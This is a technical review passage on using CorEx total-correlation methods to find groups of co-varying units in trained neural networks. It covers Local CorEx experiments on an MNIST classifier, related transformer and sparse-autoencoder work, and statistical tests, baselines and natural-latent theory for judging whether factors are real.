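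Gallagher and colleagues judged the topics comparable in quality to those from variants of latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard topic model. Other fields also use the algorithm. For example, *STED*, a method for studying gene regulation in tissue samples, uses the same soft assignment to link genes to topics.

### Anchoring a factor

The factors that explain the most dependence may not be the ones an analyst wants to study. Gallagher and colleagues therefore let users anchor a factor to chosen words. Anchoring fixes the membership weight between variable i and factor j at a value β of 1 or more, while the algorithm still updates the other weights. The weight is an exponent in the relabelling formula, so a unit that multiplies a factor's odds by 4 at a weight of 1 multiplies them by 64 when β is 3.

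Users can anchor several variables to one factor. They can also anchor one variable to several factors, which may separate its different meanings. In text, they could anchor a word with two senses to two topics and let the model assign the other words. In a neural network, they could do the same with a unit that responds to both cats and cars. If labels are available, users could add them as a binary column and anchor that column to a factor.

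Strong anchoring can also make a factor look better than it is. Suppose the anchor is independent of every other variable and the factor simply copies it. The factor's score is then

β · I(Xᵢ;Y) − I(X;Y) = (β − 1) · I(Xᵢ;Y)

When the variables share no information, the score is correctly zero at β = 1. But at β = 2, with a fair coin as the anchor, the score is 1 bit even though the factor explains no dependence. The score is therefore not a lower bound on TC when β exceeds 1. The proof that the loop never lowers the objective also assumes weights between 0 and 1. An analyst should judge an anchored factor by the information it shares with the non-anchor variables.

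Kerby and colleagues connected factors with classes more simply, by adding the network's class scores to the activations as extra columns and fitting Linear CorEx to the combined table. This shows which classes each factor is associated with, but it does not steer a factor towards a class, because the scores receive no special weight.

### The information sieve

The information sieve extracts one factor at a time. With a single factor, TC(Y) is zero, so the algorithm only has to minimise TC(X|Y). It then transforms the data to remove what the factor explained and repeats the search on the remainder. Ver Steeg compares this with the version of PCA that extracts one component at a time.

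In the ten-unit Gaussian example, the first round recovers the common factor. Subtracting 0.8·Y from each activation leaves only independent noise, so no factor remains for the second round. In the twenty-unit example, the first round removes the dependence within one group and the second removes it within the other. An analyst doesn't have to choose m in advance and can stop whenever the next factor explains too little to be useful.

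Ver Steeg describes the linear sieve as fast and practical for finding the few factors that explain the most dependence. The sieve is less suitable for finding hundreds of factors because numerical errors build up with repeated extraction. It also cannot correct a poor early factor in later rounds, whereas Linear CorEx adjusts all its factors together. Ver Steeg considers the discrete sieve impractical for most real problems because removing a factor's information from discrete data is extremely difficult.

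### Code and choice of version

According to Ver Steeg's overview, later versions cover everything the 2014 code does, so there is little reason to start with the original. Linear CorEx has two implementations. One is Ver Steeg's *LinearCorex* package, which uses a quasi-Newton method that estimates the curvature of the objective to choose better steps. When Ecosyste.ms last checked the package in October 2024, the code had not changed since November 2020, so it does not appear to be actively maintained.

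The other implementation accompanies the 2019 paper and uses PyTorch. According to GitHub's *Correlation Explanation Methods*, it makes better use of GPUs and can find slightly better solutions when the data are far from modular. Its instructions still say it should run on Python 2, which suggests they are old. Before using any of these packages on a network, an analyst should install it in a separate environment and check that it recovers the groups in a small synthetic example.

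The table gives a starting point for each kind of data. "Published" means researchers have reported the pairing on a trained network's activations, and "suggested" means the choice is based only on the type of data.

| Data | Version to try first | Main limitation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, continuous activations | Linear CorEx | Detects only dependence that appears in correlations | Published by Kerby and colleagues for a small digit classifier |
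| Activations thresholded to on or off | Topic version if most are off, otherwise Bio CorEx | Ignores how strong an activation is | Suggested |
| SAE latents | Topic version, with each latent recorded as active or inactive | Rare latents need many inputs and rank low | Suggested |
| Few inputs | Linear CorEx, with Bio CorEx as a comparison | Chance correlations can produce false groups | Suggested |
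| Labels for some inputs | Bio CorEx, with the labels as an incomplete column | The labels do not steer the factors | Suggested |
| Binary activations and a known unit or label of interest | Topic version with anchoring | Strong anchors inflate the score | Suggested |
| Continuous activations and class scores | Linear CorEx, with the scores as extra columns | The scores do not steer the factors | Published by Kerby and colleagues for the same kind of classifier |

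## Applying CorEx to the hidden layers of a trained network

The most detailed published use of CorEx on a trained network is Kerby and colleagues' study of a digit classifier. Their method, Local CorEx, sorts the inputs into clusters and fits Linear CorEx to one cluster at a time, because units that vary together on one kind of input may not on another. *Learning Local Higher-Order Interactions with Total Correlation*, a shorter account they published later in 2024, contains the main experiments but omits some of the additional ones.

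Sorting the images by digit can change which units CorEx groups together. Suppose units 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.8 on images of sevens, units 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.8 on images of eights, and all other correlations within each digit are zero. If each unit has the same mean and variance on both digits, both pairs have a correlation of 0.4 in an equal mixture of the images. CorEx would probably put all three units in one group, although units 2 and 3 are unrelated on both digits. Fitting CorEx to each digit separately avoids this mistake.

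### The Local CorEx procedure

To apply the method to a hidden layer, an analyst would:

1. Run a set of inputs through the network and record the layer's activations.
2. Embed the inputs with PHATE, a method that places similar inputs close together in a space with few dimensions.
3. Divide the embedded inputs into k clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and moves each centre to the middle of its points.
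4. Choose one cluster and fit Linear CorEx to the activations for the inputs in it.
5. Rank the factors by how much total correlation (TC) each explains.
6. For each factor, compare its mutual information with every unit. The units with the highest values are the factor's group.

PHATE converts the distances between inputs into similarities, then uses these as the probabilities of stepping from one input to another. It simulates random walks with these probabilities and assigns two inputs a small new distance if walks from them tend to end in the same places. Finally, it arranges the inputs in a few dimensions so that the distances between them match the new distances as closely as possible. Two images that look different can therefore end up in the same region if a chain of intermediate images connects them.

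In the digit study, Kerby and colleagues embedded the images rather than the activations. Their clusters therefore contain images that look alike, whether or not the network represents them similarly. Embedding the activations instead could produce clusters that reflect how the network distinguishes images, although the clusters might then differ between layers.

The table lists the settings they recommend and the ones they used for the digit classifier.

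| Setting | Recommendation | Digit classifier |
|---|---|---|
| PHATE dimensions | About 10, unless there are few variables | 10 |
| Number of clusters | Judge by eye from a two-dimensional PHATE plot | 20 |
| Inputs per cluster | At least 50 to 100 | About 500 on average |
| Number of factors | Keep those that explain more than a trivial amount of TC | The first two in each layer |
| Units per factor | Plot the mutual information in descending order and look for a cut-off | The top 50 or 80 |

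The advice on cluster size comes from synthetic data with only five groups of variables. It may be too optimistic for a wide layer, where many more chance correlations can look like groups. For example, with 200 independent Gaussian units and 535 inputs, the average raw estimate of TC is about 22 nats.

Clustering takes most of the running time. Kerby and colleagues found that this time grows little once the sample is large, because PHATE then uses a limited number of representative points. They also tried Bio CorEx within the clusters, and it performed about as well as Linear CorEx but took much longer.

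### The synthetic test

To check whether clustering helps, Kerby and colleagues used the same kind of two-cluster synthetic data as in their comparison of Linear CorEx and Bio CorEx. The clusters either had no groups in common or shared most of their groups. The researchers also varied the distance between the clusters' means, which determines how easily k-means can separate the clusters. They repeated every condition 16 times.

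For each true group, they found the factor whose mutual information with the variables best matched the group. They measured the mismatch by cosine distance, which is 0 when the two patterns are proportional and 1 when they share no variables. The table compares Linear CorEx on all the data ("global") with Local CorEx.

| Groups in the two clusters | Samples per cluster | Equal means, global | Equal means, local | Separated means, global | Separated means, local |
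|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 100 | 0.484 | 0.477 | 0.424 | 0.190 |
| Different | 1,000 | 0.516 | 0.504 | 0.408 | 0.146 |
| Different | 10,000 | 0.526 | 0.140 | 0.412 | 0.142 |
| Mostly shared | 100 | 0.207 | 0.254 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| Mostly shared | 1,000 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.182 | 0.141 |
| Mostly shared | 10,000 | 0.189 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.139 |

Local CorEx helps most when the clusters have different groups and well-separated means. With 1,000 samples per cluster, it reduces the distance from 0.408 to 0.146. When the means are equal, the distances are 0.504 and 0.516, so clustering makes almost no difference.

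With equal means, different groups and 10,000 samples per cluster, the local method scores 0.140 and the global method 0.526, although Kerby and colleagues describe the difference between the methods under equal means as negligible. The local score is as good as with separated means, so PHATE and k-means must have separated the clusters well. Clusters with equal means differ only in the directions in which their points spread, and PHATE apparently needs many points to detect this. PHATE did not help when the clusters shared most of their groups, probably because their shapes were too similar.

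Local CorEx doesn't need pure clusters. When the clusters had different groups, its results improved substantially once about 60% of the samples in a cluster came from the same source. Very small samples are a bigger problem. With 10 samples per cluster, separated means and mostly shared groups, the global method did better, with a distance of 0.255 against 0.385 for Local CorEx, because having twice as many samples mattered more than keeping the clusters apart.

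The lowest distances in the table, around 0.14, may exaggerate the method's errors. Kerby and colleagues averaged over runs with three to seven factors, although there were five true groups. A run with three factors leaves at least two groups without a factor of their own, and a run with four leaves at least one. If each of these groups has a distance of 1, they alone add 3/25, or 0.12, to the average. The researchers describe the effect of the number of factors as minimal, so this may not be the whole explanation. But when they scored each factor against its closest true group instead, Local CorEx reached 0.031 in the condition where it had scored 0.146, so nearly every factor it found was correct. The global method scored 0.401.

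Kerby and colleagues call the groups "higher-order interactions", but the groups consist of pairwise correlations among Gaussian variables. The results provide no evidence about synergy, which Linear CorEx cannot detect.

### Reading a digit classifier

Kerby and colleagues then applied Local CorEx to a network that classifies images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, and the two hidden layers they examined had 200 units each. They divided the 10,000 test images into 20 clusters and focused on cluster 16, which contained 317 fours, 212 nines and only a few other digits.

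They fitted CorEx to the activations together with the network's ten class scores, called logits, to see which digits each factor related to. In the first hidden layer, the first factor was mainly related to the logit for four. The second was related to the logits for zero, two and six, although cluster 16 contained hardly any of those digits. This is possible because the network scores every digit for every image, so its score for six can differ between two images of a four.

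To visualize what a group of units encodes, the researchers trained a decoder, a second network that rebuilds the image from hidden activations. They took the average activations for cluster 16, changed each unit's activation in proportion to the unit's mutual information with a factor, and decoded the result.

Changing the first factor's units altered the curve at the top left of the digit and made a four look more like a nine. Changing the second factor's units affected the base of the four and the height of its middle bar. The first two factors in the second hidden layer had similar but stronger effects. Kerby and colleagues suggest that the correlation structure carries over from one layer to the next.

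These pictures are only a rough guide. Mutual information has no sign, so the procedure as described raises all the units in a group together, even if some normally fall when the others rise. The decoder may then receive a combination of activations that no real image produces. Raising or lowering each unit according to the sign of its correlation with the factor would avoid this.

The factors could also reflect the images more than anything the network learned. In a separate experiment, Kerby and colleagues fitted Local CorEx directly to MNIST pixels. In a cluster of mostly nines and fours, one factor covered the place where a four bends and another covered the stem of both digits. When they fitted Linear CorEx to all the digits at once, the factors were harder to interpret. Since the pixels already have this structure, a hidden layer could show similar factors simply because it passes on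 the correlations in its input.

### Deleting the units of a factor

The deletion experiments are better evidence that the groups matter for classification. Kerby and colleagues removed the units with the highest mutual information with a factor, then measured the classifier's accuracy on each of the 20 clusters. Before deletion, accuracy ranged from 96.6% to 99.6%. They repeated the experiment with factors from cluster 12, which contained mostly eights and threes.

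| Source of the factor | Hidden layer | Factor | Units deleted | Clusters most affected | Main digits in those clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 16 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 2, 10, 16 | 4, 9 |
| Cluster 16 | 1 | 2 | 50 | 1, 2, 5, 10, 16, 17 | 4, 6, 9 |
| Cluster 16 | 2 | 1 | 80 | 2, 10, 16 | 4, 9 |
| Cluster 16 | 2 | 2 | 50 | 1, 2, 10, 16 (small effect) | 4, 6, 9 |
| Cluster 12 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 12, 13 | 3, 8 |
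| Cluster 12 | 1 | 2 | 50 | 2, 10, 12, 13, 16 | 3, 4, 8, 9 |
| Cluster 12 | 2 | 1 | 50 | 4, 12 | 3, 8 |
| Cluster 12 | 2 | 2 | 50 | 4, 9, 12 | 3, 7, 8 |

The first factor from cluster 16 gives the clearest result. Deleting 50 units (25%) from the first layer mainly reduced accuracy on fours and nines, as did deleting 80 units (40%) from the second layer. Kerby and colleagues were surprised that a network could lose so much of a layer and still classify most other digits about as well as before.

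The second factor was less specific. Deleting its units in the first layer also affected sixes. Deleting its units in the second layer had only a slight effect, but the researchers deleted 50 units there, compared with 80 for the first factor. This may partly explain the difference between the two factors in that layer.

Neither the main text nor the appendix compares these results with the effect of deleting the same number of randomly chosen units. This is a serious omission because fours and nines are easy to confuse, so almost any damage to the network might first appear as confusion between them. The results for cluster 12 partly address this problem. Deleting 50 first-layer units tied to its first factor almost exclusively affected clusters of eights, so the damage depends on which units are deleted. Random deletions would still show how much of each loss comes simply from making the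 layer smaller.

The results also don't show that CorEx was needed to find these units. Clusters 2, 10 and 16 together contained 955 fours and 936 nines, almost all of those in the test set. The deletion therefore affected fours and nines in general, rather than only the kind of image in cluster 16. An analyst might have found much the same units by ranking units by their correlation with the logit for four. Kerby and colleagues did not make that comparison.

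They describe their use of Local CorEx as unsupervised, but the logits come from a network that learned from labels. Only 10 of the 210 columns are logits, so they may have had little influence on the groups. Refitting Local CorEx without the logits would show how much influence they had.

The logits related to a factor also did not consistently match the digits affected by deleting its units. In the second layer, the first factor from cluster 12 was related to the logit for eight, and deleting its units reduced accuracy in cluster 4, which is mostly threes. But cluster 13, which is almost entirely eights, was not among the clusters most affected. Kerby and colleagues attribute this to the lower loop of the eights in cluster 13 lying further to the left. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and with 20 clusters it is easy to find a visual feature that fits. Predicting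 the affected clusters from the decoded images before deleting anything would be a stronger test.

All the deletion results come from one small classifier, and the researchers used the same test images to find the groups and to measure the damage. They plot the accuracy losses on graphs with different scales and do not give the individual values in the text, so the effect sizes are hard to compare.

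### Dropout and redundancy

Kerby and colleagues also used Linear CorEx to test whether dropout increases total correlation (TC). TC should increase if dropout makes a network store its information redundantly.

The researchers trained ten pairs of MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers and ten pairs with three. The two networks in a pair started from the same weights and had the same settings, except that one used dropout with a probability of 0.5. They then ran the images in cluster 16 through each network, fitted Linear CorEx to each layer separately, and added up the total correlation explained by the first five factors.

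| Network | Hidden layer | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 1 | 31.2 ± 1.6 | 27.2 ± 2.0 |
| Two hidden layers | 2 | 51.9 ± 2.8 | 98.1 ± 4.4 |
| Three hidden layers | 1 | 33.7 ± 2.5 | 26.4 ± 1.2 |
| Three hidden layers | 2 | 40.8 ± 2.8 | 95.9 ± 3.2 |
| Three hidden layers | 3 | 76.1 ± 4.6 | 162.4 ± 8.5 |

Dropout slightly reduced the explained TC in the first layer and roughly doubled it in every later layer. For scale, a layer with five independent groups of 40 Gaussian units would have a TC of about 76 nats if every pair within a group had a correlation of 0.58, and about 162 nats if the correlation were 0.83.

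Kerby and colleagues suggest that the first layer extracts simple, sparse features, such as small clusters of pixels, that gain little from being copied, while later layers contain more useful features that the network can spread over many units. They did not test this explanation. The main result is still convincing for these networks, because the differences are large and appear in both architectures. Chance correlations are unlikely to explain them, since both networks in each pair processed the same images. The result also agrees with Reing and colleagues, who found that groups of units in a digit classifier became more redundant as dropout increased.

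It is less clear what the extra TC consists of. Cluster 16 is a mixture of fours and nines, and units that distinguish these digits will vary together even if they duplicate no finer detail. If dropout spreads the distinction between four and nine over more units, that alone would raise TC. Repeating the measurement separately on fours and on nines would show how much of the increase remains within a single digit. The first five factors might also account for a larger share of the dependence in networks with dropout, in which case a layer's full TC would increase less than the table suggests.

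TC also increased with depth in networks trained without dropout, from 33.7 in the first of three layers to 76.1 in the last. A higher TC in one layer than in another is therefore not a sign of dropout or any other single cause.

### Transformers and sparse autoencoders

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published study that applies CorEx to a transformer or to the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Li and colleagues used it on recordings from human brains, but brains are very different from language models. The closest work on transformers uses other methods to look for similar structure.

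*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) divides the activations of language models into parts that are as independent as possible. The activations come from the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. The paper's method, neighbor distance minimization (NDM), rotates the activations and splits the new coordinates into blocks, called subspaces. It chooses the rotation that brings each activation as close as possible to its nearest neighbor within every subspace.

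The link to TC comes from the definition. If h is the full activation vector and h⁽¹⁾, …, h⁽ˢ⁾ are its parts in the S subspaces, then

TC(h⁽¹⁾, …, h⁽ˢ⁾) = Σₛ H(h⁽ˢ⁾) − H(h)

Rotation does not change H(h), so lowering the entropies of the blocks also lowers the TC between them. Closer neighbours generally mean lower entropy, although Huang and Hahn call this interpretation heuristic. CorEx keeps the original units and looks for factors that explain their dependence, whereas NDM changes the coordinates to leave little dependence between the blocks.

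NDM also determines the sizes of the subspaces. It starts with small blocks of equal size and regularly estimates the mutual information between them. If two blocks share too much information for their size, it merges them and continues training. In a toy network that compressed two groups of 20 features into 12 dimensions, NDM recovered two six-dimensional subspaces, each containing one group of features.

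Huang and Hahn then tested NDM on GPT-2 Small, using two tasks whose mechanisms earlier researchers had largely worked out. For a given piece of information, such as the previous word, they replaced the activations in one subspace with those from a different prompt and measured how much the output changed. If a single subspace contains the information, only that subspace should have a large effect. They measured how concentrated the effects were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 when one subspace accounts for almost all of the total effect.

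| Way of choosing the subspaces | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| NDM | 0.71 |
| Clusters of SAE features | 0.56 |
| Principal component analysis, two versions | 0.38 and 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Original coordinates, in order | 0.21 |

The comparison somewhat favors NDM, because Huang and Hahn chose its settings based on results from these same tests. Even so, the SAE clusters scored higher than NDM on two of the five tests before adjusting for the size or variance of the subspaces.

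Cutting the original coordinates into blocks concentrated the information no better than a random rotation did, which suggests that CorEx may work poorly on a residual stream. However, Huang and Hahn took the coordinates in their given order, whereas CorEx would choose which ones to group. It could do better, but only if the model stores separate information in separate coordinates, and the residual stream's architecture does little to encourage that.

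Huang and Hahn also applied NDM to two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. Each prompt contained a false statement followed by a question about the same fact, for example a statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and a question about his prize. The model could repeat the statement or answer from what it had learned in training. In a middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, changing one subspace interfered only with the learned answer, and changing another interfered mainly with the copied one. This is evidence that some relatively independent parts of the activations have separate uses. But nobody has worked out the full mechanism in these models, and Huang and Hahn could not find a clear meaning for some of the small subspaces.

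*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives a further reason to expect this kind of structure. In its experiments, transformers trained on synthetic sequences generated by several simpler processes in parallel represented those processes in orthogonal subspaces. For example, a source with four hidden states may be two sources with two states each, and the network can then track each one separately. This works even if the sources influence each other's later behaviour, as long as they are independent given the symbols the network has seen, which is not guaranteed in real text.

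### A difficulty with mutually exclusive features

Huang and Hahn's explanation of why subspaces form raises a problem for CorEx. They argue that a model's features come in groups, with at most one feature in each group active at a time. For example, the previous word can be "the" or "of", but not both. A model can pack such features into a small subspace because they rarely interfere with one another.

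CorEx with two-valued factors handles these groups badly. In Huang and Hahn's toy example, a group's 20 features are all inactive on 25% of inputs, and exactly one, chosen at random, is active on the other 75%. If we record only whether each feature is active, the group has a TC of 0.56 bits. The obvious factor, which records whether any feature in the group is active, has an explained TC of −0.49 bits. Conditioning on it strengthens the dependence among the features, because once we know that exactly one is active, finding it rules out the other 19. A factor that copies a single feature explains only 0.04 bits.

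Linear CorEx would also have difficulty, because the correlation between any two of these features is only −0.04. A factor with 21 values could explain all the dependence by recording which feature is active, if any, but it would merely copy the group's state. CorEx is better suited to SAE latents that are active together, such as latents that respond to different signs of the same topic.

Researchers have already looked for latents that appear together, but only in pairs. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses normalised pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two latents are active together with how often this would happen by chance. The score is 1 when two latents always appear together, however rare they are. To find unexpected links, the method keeps pairs that score above 0.8 but have very different meanings.

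The researchers tested this by adding 10 to 100 unusual texts to a collection of 10,000, such as Croatian texts with emoticons or slang-filled writing about baseball. The method recovered the planted links, and the share of relevant pairs among its results rose as they added more of these texts.

The pairwise score ranks rare links higher than TC does, because rare latents add little to TC. If ten rare latents always appeared together, their pairwise scores would all be 1, but the list would contain 45 separate pairs, and the analyst would have to recognise that they belong to one group. To find the groups, an analyst could use the pairwise score to select latents, then fit the topic version of CorEx to those latents alone.

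## Testing whether a factor is real and whether the network uses it

CorEx returns factors for any table of numbers, even pure noise. Three claims about a factor in a hidden layer need separate tests: that the units depend on one another by more than chance, that the factor is a stable summary of this dependence, and that the network's output relies on the factor. A factor can reflect real dependence and still change every time the algorithm runs, and a stable factor can describe something that doesn't affect the network's output.

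### Why noise gets a positive score

Estimates of mutual information are too high on average. Suppose a unit and a factor are two independent fair coins. In a finite sample, the factor will be on slightly more often, or slightly less often, when the unit is on. Both errors look like information, and because the estimate cannot fall below zero, they never cancel. For a unit with l levels, a factor with k values and N inputs, the average excess is roughly

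(l − 1)(k − 1) / (2N) nats

With 1,000 inputs, the estimated mutual information between two independent binary variables averages about 0.0005 nats. This is negligible for one pair, but CorEx adds up the mutual information over all units. If a layer has 4,096 independent binary units and the factor is a coin flip for each input, the expected total is about 2 nats. Explained total correlation (TC) also subtracts the information that the factor shares with the layer as a whole, but this is at most 0.69 nats for a two-valued factor, so at least 1.35 nats of false dependence are expected to remain.

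The false total hardly varies between samples because it averages over thousands of units. Its standard deviation here is about 0.05 nats, so repeating the measurement on 1,000 new inputs would give almost the same number.

Optimising the factor makes the problem worse, because CorEx searches for the labels that fit the sample best. With fair binary units, labelling each input by the sign of its projection onto the noise's first principal component raises the total to about 3.7 nats. The maximum for any two-valued factor is about 4.6 nats. Each additional factor can fit some of the remaining noise.

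Group membership has the same weakness. With 1,000 inputs, an independent unit has a 5% chance of appearing to share more than 0.0019 nats with a fixed binary factor, so about 205 of the 4,096 units would pass that threshold if all were independent. Raising the threshold to about 0.01 nats would keep the chance of any false member near 5%, but only if the analyst measures the shared information on inputs not used to fit the factor.

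### Shuffling and held-out inputs

The most direct remedy is to shuffle each unit's column separately. This keeps each unit's distribution but breaks the link between units, so any TC that CorEx then finds is false. The analyst should refit the whole model on each shuffled table, with the same settings and number of restarts, because much of the false score comes from the fitting. Comparing the real top factor with the top factor from each shuffle also accounts for the number of factors CorEx tried. If the units were independent, the real score would have a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding the scores from all 99 shuffles.

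Ordinary shuffling assumes independent inputs. Shuffling a language model's activations on successive words would break up the long runs within each text and make chance correlations look smaller than they are. If the texts have equal lengths, the analyst can instead shuffle whole texts, again separately for each unit.

Using held-out inputs removes the part of the false score that comes from fitting, but not the bias in the mutual information estimates. A coin-flip factor would still score about 2 nats on 1,000 new inputs if the analyst re-estimated the mutual informations from them. It is better to keep the fitted probabilities and average log N(x), the algorithm's measure of fit, over the new inputs. With all weights at 1, the coin-flip factor averages about −1 nat, so the test rejects it.

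Bio CorEx uses smoothing, which pulls the estimated probabilities towards independence. This matters most for rarely active units. For units active half the time, adding one imaginary input to each combination of unit and factor values lowers the false total computed from 1,000 inputs by less than 1%.

### Limits on measuring information

More careful estimation cannot remove every difficulty, because the number of samples itself limits how much mutual information can be certified. McAllester (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that a high-confidence lower bound computed from N samples, with no assumptions about the distributions, cannot exceed the order of ln N. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives a version of this result for the Kullback–Leibler divergence and concludes that the number of samples must grow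 exponentially with the mutual information.

With 10,000 inputs, ln N is 9.2 nats. By this standard, establishing Kerby and colleagues' explained TC of about 98 nats in a layer trained with dropout would require more than 10⁴² inputs. The data alone could not establish their figure, which depends on the Gaussian assumption.

This limit affects the discrete versions of CorEx less, because they assume that every variable has only a few possible values. Twenty binary units that copy one coin flip have a TC of 13.2 nats, which is more than ln 1,000, or 6.9. But 1,000 inputs are enough to estimate each unit's information about the coin flip closely, and CorEx computes its score from these small quantities. The limit matters more when an analyst tries to measure the information between two whole layers.

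Even for two binary variables, the basic formula in *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) requires about 265,000 inputs to estimate their mutual information to within 0.1 bits at 95% confidence. This is a worst-case figure, and the paper also derives intervals that depend on the observed data.

For continuous variables, *Mutual Information and Conditional Mean Prediction Error* (2014) offers a partial remedy by bounding mutual information from below using how well one variable predicts another. In its small-sample simulations, combining this bound with a standard estimator substantially improved the results. For CorEx, a shuffled baseline is usually more practical than a formal guarantee because it accounts for the effect of fitting the factor.

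### Random networks as a baseline

A higher score on the real data than on the shuffled data shows only that the units are dependent, and their shared input would make them dependent even in an untrained network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the problem with a randomly initialised BERT language model and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the model's principal components correlated "significantly" with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on its activations did better than chance.

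A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. Effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network are harder to rule out, so the paper recommends running the same analysis on a network with the same architecture and random weights. For CorEx, this would help separate what training added from structure already in the input, such as the groups Kerby and colleagues found in MNIST pixels.

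The paper lists other baselines for narrower questions. Resetting one block of layers can show whether a factor depends on training in that block, and partly trained checkpoints can show when the factor appears. Randomly rotating the activations mixes the units. If CorEx explains as much TC after the rotation, the analyst has little reason to treat the original units as natural building blocks.

### Agreement between repeated fits

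Stability has several meanings, and each repetition tests a different one:

| What changes | What agreement suggests |
|---|---|
| The random start | The search reliably reaches the same solution |
| The sample of inputs | The factor does not depend on accidents of one sample |
| The trained network | Training tends to produce the factor again |

Agreement between restarts is the weakest evidence that a factor is real. In the noise example, the sample's first principal component is the same for every run, so several runs could agree on a factor that doesn't exist. A better test is to fit CorEx separately to two halves of the inputs, apply both models to a third set of inputs, match each factor with its closest partner in the other model, and compare their values.

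Factors from separately trained networks also need to be compared by their values on the same inputs. Unit 17 in one network doesn't correspond to unit 17 in another, so the factors' lists of units would differ even if both networks represented the same thing. Factor values may also agree because both networks pass on an obvious feature of the input, so random networks are again a useful baseline.

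Some agreement between runs also comes from the method itself. In the earlier twenty-unit example, only Linear CorEx's penalty favours the two group factors over mixtures of them. Agreement on the group factors therefore shows that the penalty works, but it does not show that the data rule out the mixtures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem non-identifiability and argues that it is more fundamental than sampling error, because more data would not settle the choice.

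### Natural latents

A factor may have properties that guarantee agreement without any repeated fitting. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when two models that make the same predictions must also share a hidden variable. They call a hidden variable a latent, so a CorEx factor is one example. A latent Y is natural if it meets two conditions:

Mediation: TC(X|Y) = 0

Redundancy: I(Y; Xⱼ | all the other variables) = 0, for every j

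Mediation means that Y explains all the dependence among the variables, which is also CorEx's goal. Redundancy means that dropping any one variable loses no information about Y. Both conditions are necessary, because a constant satisfies redundancy without explaining any dependence, and a copy of the whole representation explains all of it but usually fails redundancy.

Now suppose another model uses a latent Y′. The theorem requires that:

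- both models assign the same distribution to X and divide it into the same variables;
- Y′ also makes the variables independent;
- Y and Y′ are independent given X, so they are related only through the observed variables.

Then I(Y; X|Y′) = 0, so Y′ contains all the information Y has about X. If both latents are natural, they contain the same information about X. An analyst can easily meet the last requirement by computing each factor separately from the activations, with its own random noise.

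With two variables, the intuition is that Y′ must contain any information they share, since nothing else links them once Y′ is known. Y can be recovered from either variable, so it is shared information and must be in Y′ too. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. The variables are always independent given all but one of them, so another model could use those as its latent. A latent that every such model must contain therefore has to be recoverable from the variables that remain when any one is removed.

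Real factors meet the conditions only approximately. The mediation error is the TC that remains given Y′, and the redundancy error is the information about Y lost by dropping a variable. With two variables, the information about X that Y′ lacks is at most twice the sum of the errors in the three conditions (mediation, redundancy and independence of the latents). The proven bound loosens as the number of variables grows, so Wentworth and Lorell advise grouping them, for example into two halves.

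### Ten units and a dropped one

The ten Gaussian units with pairwise correlations of 0.64 nearly meet both conditions. Mediation holds exactly, and dropping one unit lowers the share of the factor's variance that the units explain only slightly, from 94.7% to 94.1%. This loses about 0.05 of the 1.47 nats of information that the layer contains about the factor.

This requires the noisy version of the factor. If an analyst used the exact average of the ten activations instead, they could calculate any one activation from the average and the other nine. The average would then contain information about each unit that the other nine lack, and redundancy would fail badly.

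The guarantee is still fairly loose. If the analyst splits the units into two groups of five, each group determines 89.9% of the factor's variance, and removing one group loses 0.32 nats of information about the factor. The bound then allows another model's latent to lack up to 0.64 of the 1.47 nats. Adding units doesn't reduce the information lost by removing half of them, because more units also reveal finer detail about a continuous factor. In a large group, this loss approaches 0.35 nats.

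A coarser factor can have a much stronger guarantee. In a September 2025 revision of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias is unknown. The two batches almost always have the same majority result. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines this majority to within about 0.12 bits. Recording a CorEx factor only as "high" or "low" may similarly give a stronger guarantee than recording its exact value.

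The revised version has a stricter redundancy condition, which requires each variable alone to determine the latent. Its conclusion is also stronger, since any mediating latent then determines the natural one, with an error of at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. The ten units do not qualify, because a single unit determines only 64% of the factor's variance. In an update to their post *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell reported a fatal flaw in their proof that if a latent meets the weaker, probabilistic conditions, then one that meets the strict conditions also exists.

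### Objections to natural latents

The theorem assumes that the two models agree exactly about X, and approximate agreement may not be enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post by the theory's developers, gives a counterexample with two strings of a million bits. One model assigns a probability close to 1 to the second string being a copy of the first, while the other assigns a probability close to 1 to the strings being independent. Each model assigns the other possibility a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰.

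The two distributions are only about 50 bits apart in Kullback–Leibler divergence, yet the first has a nearly natural latent containing a million bits, while the second has one containing no information. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold for an analyst who compares factors from slightly different data, even if some readers were right to reply that a little evidence should sometimes change how we divide up the world.

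The post describes a partial fix, which is to build a latent by resampling, or redrawing every variable from its distribution given all the others. Latents built this way stay similar when the distributions are similar, although the bound weakens as the number of variables grows. According to *calculating natural latents via resampling*, such a latent also comes within a known margin of the best natural latent for the data, so if it performs poorly, no natural latent can perform much better.

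A more basic objection is that two trained networks do not have the same X. Their units differ, so the theorem does not directly show whether their factors correspond. It applies more naturally to two CorEx models of one layer, but even then it depends on treating the units as the right variables, which is doubtful for a residual stream.

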